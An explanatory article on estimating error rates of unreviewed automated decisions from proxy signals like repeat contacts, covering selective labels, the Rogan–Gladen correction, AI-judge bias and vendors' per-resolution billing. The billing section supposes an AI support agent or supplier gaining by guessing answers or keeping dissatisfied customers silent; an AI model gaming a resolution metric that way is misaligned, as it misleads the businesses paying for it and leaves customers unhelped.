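# Indirect signs of error in automated decisions that nobody reviews

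## Unreviewed decisions, true errors and the signals they leave

Software now makes many routine decisions. A company's support system answers a question and closes the ticket, a bank's system approves or declines a card payment while the customer waits, and a government agency's program works out whether an applicant qualifies for a benefit. Each of these is an *unreviewed automated decision* if it takes effect without a person checking it.

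Some unreviewed automated decisions are wrong, but nobody knows how many because nobody checks them. Organizations therefore count later events that may indicate an error, such as a customer writing in again, a cardholder disputing a payment, or an applicant winning an appeal. An event used this way is a *proxy signal*. Organizations record most of these events anyway, so the signals take little extra work to collect. They are harder to interpret, because their meaning depends on how often people react to wrong decisions and how often they react to right ones. An organization that reviews nothing has measured neither rate.

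### Three decisions that nobody checks

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop because a parcel has not arrived. The shop's AI agent looks up the tracking record, finds the word "delivered", suggests asking the neighbors and marks the ticket as resolved. The answer was right if a neighbor has the parcel, but wrong if the courier left it at the wrong house, in which case the shop owes a refund. The shop's database holds the same closed ticket either way. A customer who still has no parcel may write again, or may give up and buy elsewhere next time.

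A fraud model scores each card payment, and the bank's system approves payments that score below a set limit and declines the rest. If a thief made an approved payment, the bank usually learns of it only when the cardholder notices it on a statement. The cardholder can then dispute the payment through the bank and may get the money back, which is called a *chargeback*. A declined payment leaves less evidence because no money moved and there is nothing to dispute. The bank's records do not show whether the person using the card was a thief or its owner.

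A program might refuse a benefit claim after comparing the applicant's stated income with a legal limit. If the program treated a one-off payment as regular income, the refusal is wrong. But the file contains only the figures the program used, and the applicant may not know there is a mistake to appeal against.

EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) describes a real case of the benefit type. In Australia, assessors enter an older person's details into a digital tool, and algorithms then set the person's funding classification and, for support at home, a priority category. The law does not let assessors replace the result, even when they judge it clinically inappropriate. The department responsible pointed to more than 200,000 completed assessments that had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints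 about government, found that the department had run the system unreasonably, but the investigation did not test whether the clinical results were correct or establish how often people received an incorrect outcome.

A competent reviewer could settle any one of these cases by gathering the facts, but that takes staff time, and the organization automated the decision to save that time.

### Selective labels

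Machine-learning researchers call a recorded true outcome a "label". They speak of *selective labels* when the true outcome is available only for some cases and the decision helps determine which. Lakkaraju and colleagues named the problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as their example. A court finds out whether a defendant fails to return for a hearing only if the judge released that defendant, so the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample of all defendants. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) makes the same point about lending and hiring. A lender sees repayment or default only on loans it made, and an employer sees job performance only from people it hired.

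A similar problem arose much earlier in medicine. Doctors tend to order a definitive test only for patients who already look ill, so an accuracy figure based on those patients may be wrong for everyone else. Medical statisticians call this verification bias, and *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the work on it to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a company that made very small loans. Human loan officers had made the past decisions, and the company had repayment records only for the loans they approved. D'Amour could use those records to test a stricter system, because they showed whether borrowers had repaid the loans that the system would have refused. The records were not enough to test a more lenient system, because they did not cover the applicants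 whom the officers had refused and the system would have accepted. For a more lenient system, the data give only a range for how it compares with the officers. With a single set of past decisions and no other information about the applicants, the width of that range is proportional to the share of applicants whom the officers refused and the system would accept.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) separates two kinds of missing label in its framework. Some labels exist but are hidden. For example, a refused benefit applicant either met the income rule or did not, and a reviewer could still find out. Other labels never exist, such as whether a refused borrower would have repaid, because nobody made the loan. Reviewing old files can recover hidden labels, but to learn about repayment among refused borrowers, the lender would have to lend to some of them.

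Wrong approvals and wrong refusals therefore leave different traces, and which of them is easier to see varies with the kind of decision.

| Decision | After a wrong approval | After a wrong refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Refund request in a support ticket | The shop loses money; the customer has no reason to write again | The customer may reopen the ticket or make contact again |
| Card payment | The cardholder may notice and dispute it | The customer may try another card or shop; no dispute is possible |
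| Benefit claim | The agency overpays; a later audit may find it | The applicant may appeal, if the applicant suspects a mistake |

An error leaves a trace when somebody loses by the decision, notices, and has somewhere to take the matter. In payments and loans, the visible errors are wrong approvals, while in refunds and benefits they are mostly wrong refusals, because the person refused can complain. D'Amour adds that in lending, the visible mistakes mainly hurt the lender and the invisible ones mainly hurt the applicant. A bank that judged its fraud model by chargebacks alone could improve its figures by declining more payments, and the customers it wrongly turned away would not appear in those figures.

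### What counts as an error

A *true error* is a decision that a competent reviewer with the full facts would find wrong by the stated standard. For example, a program makes a true error when it refuses an applicant who meets every condition. In everyday use, "error" can also mean a correct decision that turns out badly or displeases someone. A lender that follows sound criteria makes a correct decision when it approves a borrower who then loses a job and defaults. A shop is also correct to refuse a refund three months after its return period ended, though the customer may write back several times to complain.

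Proxy signals can follow correct decisions as well as errors. A loan default or an angry email may look like evidence of error even when a reviewer would uphold the decision. An error can also leave no signal, as when a customer is delighted to receive a refund that the shop did not owe.

Whether a decision is a true error also depends on the stated standard. In the Australian case, a funding classification could follow the algorithm's rules exactly and still seem clinically inappropriate to the assessor. The standard could be the rules or the person's clinical need, and someone has to choose one before counting errors. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) calls for measures of decision quality that cover both the process (how the decision weighed the relevant factors, and whether the procedure was fair) and the outcome (whether it led to something beneficial). Most proxy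 signals give only indirect evidence about the process, through somebody's reaction to the result.

Real reviewers are also less reliable than the ideal reviewer in the definition. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore, using conversations generated for testing. Two people independently checked the same 80 conversations for defects and agreed on 72. One flagged 15 conversations and the other 9, and in seven of the eight disagreements one reader had found a real defect that the other had missed. A single careful reader's error count is therefore likely to be somewhat low.

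### How a recorded outcome departs from the intended one

Guerdan and colleagues wrote about systems that help people decide, but most of their framework also applies to systems that decide alone. They start from the outcome that an expert cares about, which is often impossible to observe directly, and list five ways the outcome in the database can differ from it.

*Outcome measurement error* is a systematic gap between the outcome of interest and its stand-in. Courts, for instance, care about reoffending but record re-arrests. Another example is a reopened ticket used as a stand-in for a wrong answer. *Intervention effects* arise because the decision changes what happens next. Enrolling a patient in a treatment program can raise their medical costs while improving their health, so someone who reads high costs as a sign of poor health will misjudge the program. With *selective labels*, nobody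 sees the outcome of the option that the decision-maker did not choose.

*Selection bias* worsens the problem of selective labels. If past decisions favored some groups, the recorded outcomes over-represent those groups. Guerdan and colleagues cite evidence that models predicting re-arrest performed worse for groups that courts had historically denied bail. *Confounding* occurs when something unrecorded influenced both the decision and the outcome, such as a remark a social worker heard by telephone. A system that decides alone uses only its recorded inputs, so confounding is less likely. Confounding can return when the system passes its harder cases to staff and an analyst compares the two sets of results.

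Of the five, only outcome measurement error can arise when the decision does not affect the outcome, as when a model estimates the nutritional content of a meal. Researchers have mostly studied this simpler case. Guerdan and colleagues examined 72 experiments on people making decisions with the help of algorithms. In 66 of them, the researchers assumed that the recorded outcome was the outcome of interest, that the person and the model saw the same information, and that decisions did not affect outcomes. None of these assumptions is safe when the decision is to close a ticket or refuse a claim.

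### Four measures and one identity

Outcome measurement error has the advantage that it can be quantified. The *signal rate* is the share of all decisions followed by the signal, and is the only one of these figures that an organization can calculate directly from its records. *Sensitivity* is the share of wrong decisions followed by the signal, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of right decisions followed by it. *Precision* is the share of signalled decisions that were wrong. Medical papers call precision positive predictive value, and also tend to report specificity, which is one minus the false-alarm rate.

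Every signal follows either a wrong decision or a right one. Adding up the two groups gives an identity that *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* states for diagnostic tests and that holds just as well for complaints:

signal rate = error rate × sensitivity + (1 − error rate) × false-alarm rate

Suppose a support system resolves 10,000 tickets and gets 500 wrong, an error rate of 5%. The proxy signal is a repeat contact, which follows 40% of the wrong resolutions and 4% of the right ones.

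| | Repeat contact | No repeat contact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong resolutions | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Right resolutions | 380 | 9,120 | 9,500 |
| All resolutions | 580 | 9,420 | 10,000 |

The company sees 580 signals, a signal rate of 5.8%, which is close to the true error rate of 5% only by coincidence. The system had mishandled only 200 of the 580 signalled tickets, so precision is 34%. The other 380 signals came from customers whose tickets it had handled correctly, and 300 errors produced no signal. False alarms outnumber detected errors because the false-alarm rate of 4% applies to nineteen times as many tickets as the sensitivity of 40%.

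Repeat contacts are still a useful signal for finding errors, but a much worse one for counting them. A ticket with a repeat contact is about seven times as likely to be wrong as a ticket picked at random, so it makes sense for a reviewer with limited time to start with those tickets.

Suppose everyone becomes half as likely to make contact again, perhaps because the company has moved the contact button to a less obvious page. Sensitivity falls to 20% and the false-alarm rate to 2%. The same 10,000 tickets with the same 500 errors now produce 290 signals, so the signal rate drops to 2.9%. A manager would see complaints fall by half, even though the system makes as many errors as before and 400 of them now go unnoticed instead of 300. Precision stays the same, so spot checks of the signalled tickets would not reveal the change either.

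A real improvement can look smaller than this false one. At the original rates, if engineers cut the errors from 500 to 100, the 100 wrong tickets produce 40 signals and the 9,900 right ones produce 396, for a signal rate of 4.4%. Cutting the errors by four fifths therefore lowers the signal rate by only a quarter. The rate cannot fall below 4% however good the system becomes, because even right decisions produce signals at that rate.

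Sensitivity and the false-alarm rate also depend on how long the organization waits, since signals that arrive late or never get counted lower both.

### Solving for the error rate

If the identity links the signal rate to the error rate, an analyst can turn it around:

error rate = (signal rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) introduced it and showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. In the ticket example, the correction gives (5.8% − 4%) ÷ (40% − 4%) = 5%, which is correct.

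People who use one AI model to grade another have recently started using the correction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of an AI judge that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. By the identity, a model that got every question wrong would score 30% with this judge, and a perfect model would score 90%.

The correction depends on the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate, and a small mistake in either can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose the company in the ticket example believes the false-alarm rate is 5% when it is really 4%. The formula then gives 0.8 ÷ 35, or 2.3%, less than half the true error rate. If the company assumes 3%, the estimate is 7.6%, and at 6% it falls below zero. A mistake about sensitivity does less harm here. Assuming 50% instead of 40% lowers the estimate from 5% to 3.9%. The false-alarm rate matters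 more, again because there are so many right decisions. Each percentage point changes the expected number of signals by 95 in this example, and the wrong decisions produced only 200 signals in total.

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, work through a medical case that shows the same weakness. Of 225 pregnant women in East Africa who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. An earlier study comparing a commonly used rapid test with a laboratory test found that the rapid test was positive for 208 of 221 infected women and 1 of 32 uninfected women. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimated share of women with HIV to 2.4%, less than half the raw figure. But the false-alarm rate is based on a single false positive. If that woman had tested negative, the corrected share would have been 5.7%, and if one more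 of the 32 had tested positive, it would have been below zero. Edwards and colleagues report a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate.

Estimates below zero occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) studied how faithfully AI recommenders keep to a catalog, using another AI model as the judge. For one film catalog, the paper estimated the judge's specificity from only three hand-labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The paper kept the uncorrected rates as its main result. A negative estimate is at least a useful warning that the assumed rates are inconsistent with the observed signal rate. In the ticket example, a company that still used its old rates of 40% and 4% after hiding the contact button would get an estimate of minus 3%, and could conclude that its customers' behavior had changed.

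Errors in the signal matter most when the signal rate is low. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI model to judge whether two peer reviews of a scientific paper made the same criticism, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. Correcting for these two rates changed raw rates of around 20% by less than one percentage point. The largest changes came at raw rates between about 5% and 8%. For example, a raw rate of 6% becomes 3.3%. Organizations hope that their automated decisions have low error rates, so they will often be working in this range.

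The formula fails when sensitivity equals the false-alarm rate, because the denominator is then zero. A signal that follows right and wrong decisions equally often carries no information about errors. The automatic check on the ordering agent that Zhang and colleagues studied is an extreme example, because a signal that never occurs is equally absent after right and wrong decisions. The check flagged none of 100 test conversations, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. It fired only when the agent crashed, gave no response or broke one of a few hard rules, so it could not detect a phantom item in a customer's cart. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a rate of zero from such a check puts no limit on the true rate. That conclusion holds only when nobody knows the check's sensitivity. If a company had good evidence that repeat contacts follow 40% of wrong resolutions,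 10,000 tickets without a repeat contact would strongly suggest that very few were resolved wrongly.

Good evidence about the two rates has to come from people reviewing decisions, so the correction is not always worth the effort. For example, the company might have reviewed 1,000 randomly chosen tickets last year, found 50 wrong and 950 right, and measured the sensitivity and false-alarm rate from them. It then applies those rates to this year's 10,000 tickets and estimates that 5% are wrong. The variance formula from Edwards and colleagues gives a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 9% around that estimate. If the company instead reviewed 1,000 of this year's tickets and counted the wrong ones, the interval would be about 3.6% to 6.4%, so direct review is the better use of the same labor in this example. The correction makes more sense when reliable rates already exist, or when nobody can review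 the new decisions. Methods that use several signals at once are intended to get around the shortage of reviewed cases.

### Comparing two systems

Many organizations only want to know whether a new system is better than the old one, not its exact error rate. The signal's imperfections cancel out in this comparison if its sensitivity and false-alarm rate are the same for both systems. The difference between the error rates is then the difference between the signal rates divided by (sensitivity − false-alarm rate). As long as the signal is more common after wrong decisions than after right ones, the system with the higher signal rate has the higher error rate, even if the sensitivity and false-alarm rate are unknown.

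If sensitivity and false-alarm rates differ between systems, the system that makes more errors can have the lower signal rate. The ticket system above has an error rate of 5% and a signal rate of 5.8%. A second system gets 8% of its tickets wrong, but its customers are half as likely to make contact again, so its sensitivity is 20% and its false-alarm rate is 2%. Its signal rate is therefore only 3.4%.

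Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data when two AI judges graded the responses of two other models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was more accurate by 4.8 percentage points, but one judge's raw verdicts put it behind by 12.7 points and the other's by 11.5. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma 3 than for Qwen 2.5. For one judge, the difference between the chances of passing a right answer and a wrong one was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 for Gemma 3.

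Correcting both models with one shared pair of rates made the error larger, putting Gemma 3 behind by 33.0 and 21.8 points. With shared rates, the false-alarm rate cancels out of the comparison, so the formula divides the raw gap by the difference between the two rates. A raw gap of 12.7 points divided by 0.38 is about 33 points, still in the wrong direction. Separate rates for each model removed the confident wrong answer but left intervals too wide to use. One ran from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead. On mathematics questions, the two models were practically level, but the raw verdicts still put Gemma 3 behind by about 4 points. A small difference in signal rates is therefore weak evidence, even when the judges look reasonably good.

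The same caution applies to comparing one system at two dates, or one system serving two groups of customers. Sending incoming tickets to the old and new systems at random removes differences between the customers and their problems, but not differences that the systems themselves cause. A chatbot that gives wrong answers fluently and confidently may well draw fewer repeat contacts than a clumsy one that makes the same mistakes. Edwards and colleagues advise estimating sensitivity and specificity separately within each group unless there is reason to assume they are equal. For two support systems, that means having people review a sample of tickets from each.

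## Reopened tickets and repeat contacts

Support departments use several similarly named measures of second contacts, and a company can do well on one and badly on another.

A *reopened ticket* is one that the company had marked as solved but that became active again because the customer replied in the same thread. A *repeat contact* can take any form. Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, defines it as the same person returning about the same issue within a set time, such as 24, 48 or 72 hours. The customer with the missing parcel reopens the ticket by replying that no neighbor has it. If the customer starts a new chat instead, that is a repeat contact, but the old ticket stays closed.

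*First-contact resolution* is the share of issues that a company solves at the first attempt. Zendesk's definition requires no follow-up contact, while Microsoft's *Measuring What Matters* also excludes callbacks and transfers. If a chatbot passes a customer to a person who fixes the problem in the same conversation, the issue can count as resolved under Zendesk's definition but not under Microsoft's. Companies usually calculate this measure from the absence of repeat contacts because databases don't directly record whether a problem was solved.

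*Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* (2023), a paper on virtual assistants, defines the *containment* rate as the share of conversations that the chatbot does not hand to a human agent for quality reasons. The rate does not measure whether anyone solved the customer's problem. Companies also use "deflection" and "automation" in much the same sense. An *assumed resolution* is one that the company infers because the customer received an answer and did not ask for more help.

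Assumed resolution means counting a case as a success when no proxy signal appears. In the earlier ticket example, the 300 wrong resolutions without a repeat contact would all count as resolved.

### What suppliers count as a resolution

These definitions now affect bills, because several suppliers charge for each resolution. Intercom's AI support agent, Fin, costs $0.99 per resolution. HubSpot has charged $0.50 since April 2026, and CX Today's *Why Salesforce Agentforce Contact Center Just Changed the Automation Scorecard* puts Salesforce's price at $2.

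The table compares Fin's rules with those of HubSpot (*Analyze customer agent's performance*), Microsoft (*Analyze conversational agents*), Atlassian (*About customer service agent resolutions*), Zendesk and Gorgias, which sells support software to online shops.

| Supplier | What counts as success | Window | Is silence enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin | The customer confirms, or leaves after an answer without asking for more help | 24 hours | Yes |
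| HubSpot | The agent shared a source or performed an action, and the visitor did not trigger a handoff to a person | 72 hours | Yes |
| Microsoft | The user confirms, or the session times out with nothing waiting for the user's input | Session timeout | Yes |
| Gorgias | The customer needs no human agent | 72 hours | Yes |
| Zendesk | The customer does not follow up, and a language model approves the transcript | 72 hours | No |
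| Atlassian | The agent gives a complete answer without a handoff, and a language model judges the issue resolved | None in the definition | No |

Microsoft and Intercom both classify a customer's silence by what the AI agent did last. When a customer leaves without replying to Fin, Intercom's agent, Intercom counts and charges for a resolution if Fin had given an answer, but records the conversation as abandoned and charges nothing if Fin had asked a clarifying question. Intercom therefore earns more from silent customers when Fin guesses at an answer than when it asks for clarification.

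The same events can also change category when a supplier rewrites its rules. HubSpot used to exclude from its resolved count any conversation handed to a person within 72 hours. It now does so only if the visitor caused the handoff, so a conversation that a manager assigns to a colleague can still count as resolved. HubSpot also fixes the status after 72 hours, so a later complaint does not change it. Zendesk, by contrast, has tightened its rules. Previously, some automatic replies counted as resolutions if nobody answered within 72 hours. Since May 2026, unless the language model marks the conversation as resolved, silence has counted only as a "contained resolution", which is not deducted from the resolutions a Zendesk customer has paid for.

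### How a company detects a repeat contact

A company that wants to count repeat contacts has to recognize the customer, decide whether the issue is the same, search every channel and choose a time window.

Repeat contacts are hard to count when customers are hard to identify. *RehearsalBench* (2026), a test of whether AI models can predict the effects of changing a company, uses a US bank's call-center records from 2001 to 2003. Only half of the calls have an identified caller, and the benchmark calculates its repeat rate from those calls. The rate is accurate for customers whom the bank always identifies. But if the bank identifies callers at random, half of the second calls from known customers will be recorded as anonymous, and the measured rate will be about half the real one. Shared phone numbers cause the opposite error, because a call from one member of a household can be mistaken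 for a repeat call from another.

Deciding whether two contacts are about the same issue takes some judgment. A company can compare category codes, order numbers or the text of the messages. Category codes are too broad if a customer has two late parcels, since both contacts fall under "delivery". They can also be too narrow, since a customer who first asks where a parcel is and later demands a refund has one problem, but the messages may carry different codes. *RehearsalBench* avoids this judgment by counting any call within 24 hours as a repeat, so its repeat rate includes new questions.

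Repeat-contact tracking often misses customers who return through a different channel. evidueMaker (2026), in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, asked other Fin users whether they had checked for customers who later emailed or phoned. The poster, who was exploring a product in this area, pointed out that Intercom links a return to the first conversation only if the customer uses the same thread. Nobody in the discussion offered a measured rate. Zendesk similarly warns that a customer who starts in chat, follows up by email and then calls may appear as three separate successes.

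One reply in that discussion sets out a workable procedure. The company exports the conversations that Fin resolved and the contacts from every other system, puts email addresses and phone numbers into one format, and joins the records by customer. It flags contacts within 72 hours, repeats the count for seven days, and has someone read a sample to separate old issues from new ones. Without the last step, the company would report every returning customer as a failure.

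A longer window catches more errors but also produces more false alarms. Suppose a customer has unrelated questions at random, on average once every 50 days. The chance that one falls within 24 hours of an earlier contact is about 2%, rising to 6% for 72 hours and 13% for a week. Each extra day therefore adds false alarms if the company doesn't check whether both contacts concern the same issue. But a short window misses customers who need time to discover the mistake. If the shop's agent wrongly says that a refund will arrive within a week, a sensible customer will wait a week before complaining.

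### Four cases that test the signal

The table shows three ways of counting applied to four customers, assuming that the window is long enough and the company recognizes each customer.

| Customer | Any return in the same channel | Same issue in any channel | Silence in the original thread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received a right answer and starts a new chat with a new question | False alarm | Correctly ignored | Correctly counted as resolved |
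| Received a wrong answer and gives up | Missed | Missed | Wrongly counted as resolved |
| Received a wrong answer and believes it | Missed | Missed | Wrongly counted as resolved |
| Received a wrong answer and phones | Missed | Detected | Wrongly counted as resolved |

Better matching of contacts accounts for customers who return with a new question or phone the company, but it can't detect those who give up or believe a wrong answer, because they don't contact the company again. For example, a customer whose warranty has six months left may accept a chatbot's answer that it has expired, thank the chatbot and pay for a repair.

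Customers who give up on a company may also look for help elsewhere. Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers and found that in their latest service interaction they were about three times as likely to have used an outside AI tool, such as ChatGPT, as a company's own chatbot. The survey does not show how many had first received a wrong answer from the company. But a customer who gets a wrong answer and then solves the problem with an outside tool makes no repeat contact.

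Even a correctly matched return can be a false alarm. One respondent to evidueMaker, whose company has about 2,000 conversations a month, audited Fin's resolutions and found a handful in which the customer was still struggling. Some of these customers had returned through another channel and asked for a person. On review, Fin's first answer was almost always good, but the customer had not followed it or liked it. This is one user's account, without published counts, but it fits the earlier distinction between an error and an unwelcome correct decision.

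### Repeat contacts beside expert review

To find out how well repeat contacts match true errors, a company has to measure both. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) did this at T-Tech, where an AI agent answers questions about a referral program. For eight days, they randomly assigned customers to the new agent or the older scripted bot, with about 17,500 conversations on each side. Trained assessors then reviewed random samples totaling 747 interactions, without knowing which system had produced them. An error counted only if at least three of five assessors chose the same category.

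| Measure | Scripted bot | AI agent | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions with an error, by expert review | 25.9% | 9.3% | −64% |
| Repeat contact within 24 hours | 25.6% | 21.9% | −14% |
| Repeat contact within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% | −15% |
| Repeat contact within five days | 42.7% | 39.8% | −7% |
| Customer asked for a human operator | 11.8% | 11.7% | −1% |
| Conversation closed without an operator | 63.3% | 80.8% | +28% |

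Repeat contacts fell along with errors, so they indicated which system was better, but they greatly understated the improvement. Requests for an operator barely changed. Customers rated the AI agent slightly lower, at 4.38 against 4.45, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The identity from the previous section gives a rough idea of why. If the two systems had the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate, the 48-hour figures imply that customers came back after about 57% of interactions with an error and 26% of those without one. Only about 18% of the AI agent's repeat contacts would then have followed an error. The rest would have followed interactions in which the assessors found no error.

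The five-day figures call for caution because the same calculation puts sensitivity at 56%, slightly below the 48-hour figure. Sensitivity cannot fall over a longer window, which can only add contacts. The small review sample could explain this, or the two systems may have had different rates. The timing of the returns certainly differed. Between 48 hours and five days, another 8.6% of the scripted bot's conversations and 10.9% of the AI agent's had a first repeat contact. The AI agent's advantage was therefore smaller at five days than at 48 hours.

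Even a five-day window is too short to catch some mistakes. Stoianov and colleagues give a hypothetical example of an agent that promises a customer a bonus within eight days, with no source for that deadline. The customer could not notice the broken promise until all three windows had closed.

Containment was a poor guide to serious errors in an earlier nine-day trial, in which the same team compared several candidate agents. Experts reviewed 800 conversations from each of the three agents that the team had trained itself. One agent closed 82.2% of conversations without an operator and made critical errors in 3.1% of the reviewed sample. The version that T-Tech chose closed 84.4% and made critical errors in 0.9%. Their containment rates differed by only 2.2 percentage points, but the first agent made critical errors more than three times as often.

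*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) tested another T-Tech system, which operates the support software itself and passes uncertain steps to staff. The system completed 45% of sessions without an operator and cut the time operators spent per customer by 39%. Operators also scored how correctly issues were resolved with the system and with all-human service, without knowing which was which, and the scores showed no statistically significant difference. That review is better evidence of quality than the automation rate, because the team counted a session as automated if the customer did not reply before a timeout, and treated any later message as a new session.

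This way of counting can hide failures. If 20 of 100 customers receive a useless answer, return after the timeout and get a good answer from the system, the company records all 120 sessions as automated. Counting by customer and issue would show that the system solved 80 of 100 problems at the first attempt.

### When AI helps human agents

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied customer service at Alibaba, where people worked with AI suggestions, so these were not unreviewed decisions. The study is still useful because it compared same-issue returns with customer ratings across about 2.56 million chats. For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave 2,895 randomly chosen chat agents an assistant that suggested a diagnosis and a solution, while 3,045 others worked without it. Customers returned with the same issue within three days after 38% of the chats.

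Access to the assistant shortened chats by 1.1% and raised the average rating by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. Many agents rarely used the suggestions, and the estimated effect of actual use on ratings was larger, at 0.184 points. Neither access nor use had a detectable effect on whether customers returned within three days. Ni and colleagues contrast these results with an earlier technical support study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), in which AI help raised the number of issues resolved per hour but changed satisfaction and resolution rates little on average.

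The average also hid a decline among Alibaba's best-rated agents. Using the assistant lowered their ratings and raised three-day returns. They spent longer away from each chat, and more of their customers made contact again within ten minutes. Ni and colleagues suggest that the tool disrupted how these agents handled several chats at once.

The 38% figure also shows why a repeat rate needs a comparison group. If 38% of customers contact a company again after it replaces its staff with an AI agent, the company can't tell whether the AI is to blame without knowing the earlier rate, which could have been just as high.

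The best-known claim about repeat contacts comes from Klarna, a Swedish payments company, which announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%. The announcement gave no time window for counting repeat inquiries and no rule for matching them, so outsiders could not tell whether customers had received better answers or had stopped asking. In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered quality. Klarna kept the AI assistant but began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a human.

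### What happens when silence earns money

Payment per resolution gives suppliers a reason to care about results, but also a reason to prefer that dissatisfied customers stay silent. Under Intercom's published rules, if a frustrated customer leaves after Fin's answer, Intercom counts an assumed resolution and charges for it. It cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, even in another billing period, but not if the customer phones instead.

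Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* describes a less obvious case, in which a customer asks for a person but the business has set Fin to collect information first. If the customer then stops replying without supplying it, the conversation still counts as resolved, despite the request for a person, and Intercom charges for it.

Staff corrections can also go uncounted. In February 2025 a business customer, bosbeest, complained in *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design* that Intercom had billed conversations as assumed resolutions even though colleagues had spotted and corrected wrong answers before the end user could ask for a person. Intercom had told customers at an event that a staff reply would prevent the charge. It withdrew that statement in another of bosbeest's discussions, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, and explained that the charge depends on whether the end user asks for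 further help.

In the ticket example, if a supplier earned $0.99 for every ticket without a repeat contact, it could earn more by hiding the contact button than by eliminating every error. Eliminating every error would reduce the 580 repeat contacts to 400 and earn the supplier another $178. If hiding the button halved repeat contacts to 290, the supplier would earn another $287.

Suppliers do not always control that button, and the forum complaints do not show that any supplier has tuned its agent to exploit the rules. But a business that controls it has a similar incentive, because a conversation with a member of staff usually costs more than $0.99. Gartner found that 87% of customers consider it essential that companies using generative AI offer a way to reach a person. Gartner analyst Eric Keller adds that customers who go through several failed AI conversations before reaching a person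 are less likely to use the tool again. A business that makes its staff hard to reach may therefore see fewer repeat contacts for some time, including from customers with new problems.

Closing tickets early has a similar effect. If the company marks a ticket as solved before the customer has tried the answer, the window starts then and may end before the customer can report a failure. In systems that lock old tickets, a late reply creates a new ticket, so it doesn't raise the reopening rate.

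### Confirmation and transcript checks

Suppliers know about the objection. Zendesk's *Resolution is the only customer service outcome that matters* criticizes competitors for logging a resolution after a short wait, whether or not the customer got what they needed. Salesforce, which has agreed to buy Fin, doesn't charge for its own Help Agent when a customer gives negative feedback or asks for a person. It also promises no charge if the customer "walks away unhappy", but a customer who leaves in silence has neither given feedback nor asked for a person. Info-Tech Research Group warns buyers that they could pay for conversations that look resolved on a dashboard but cause trouble later.

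Asking customers to confirm is better than relying on silence, because it gives dissatisfied customers an easy way to object. But it still measures the customer's opinion. Fin accepts "Ok thanks" as confirmation, though polite customers also say this when they haven't been helped. A customer who wrongly believes that a warranty has expired may also confirm sincerely. The field studies add to the doubt, because T-Tech's ratings did not improve when errors fell by 64%, and Alibaba's ratings improved without any fall in same-issue returns.

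Zendesk's transcript check can identify some of the customers who give up. Zendesk gives the example of a customer who asks to cancel a flight for a refund and receives only a link to the account settings. A language model that reads the exchange should detect that nobody canceled the flight. Zendesk also charges only for conversations that pass the check, so it isn't paid just because a customer stops replying.

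The check is much weaker when the answer is relevant but false. In the parcel example, the transcript contains a sensible suggestion based on a tracking record, but no sign that the courier went to the wrong house. A transcript can also contain a promised refund that the payment system never issued, which only the payment records would show. A chat transcript also doesn't include a later phone call. The supplier runs the check that determines its own income, and the model that does the checking also makes errors, so a buyer would need to know how often it approves a wrong resolution.

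Stoianov and colleagues used a more demanding check in their offline tests. An AI judge, calibrated against human reviewers, compared each answer with the records and rules that the agent had retrieved. A buyer could do something similar by giving reviewers a random sample of approved conversations, along with the order, payment and contact records. The sample has to include customers who never came back.

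## Return visits and later diagnoses in medicine

Hospitals faced a similar problem long before chatbots. When an emergency doctor finds nothing serious and sends a patient home, usually nobody checks the diagnosis. If the patient comes back two days later in a worse state, the doctor may have missed something, or the illness may simply have progressed.

Clinicians made most of the decisions that medical researchers have studied, so the error rates do not carry over to software. The research is still informative because experts read the records of patients who returned or received a later diagnosis, and judged whether the first decision was wrong. Medicine therefore has measured figures for precision (the share of signals that reflect a real error), which support departments mostly lack. A few studies also looked at patients with no such signal.

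### How an electronic trigger works

An *electronic trigger* is a rule that searches patient records for a sequence of events that may follow a diagnostic error. In *Machine Learning to Enhance Electronic Detection of Diagnostic Errors* (2024), Zimolzak, Wei and colleagues wrote two such rules for emergency departments in the US Veterans Affairs health system. One rule picked out patients with risk factors for stroke who came in with dizziness or vertigo, went home, and were hospitalized within 30 days with a stroke or a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain. The other picked out patients who came in with abdominal pain and an abnormal temperature, went home, and were hospitalized within 10 days.

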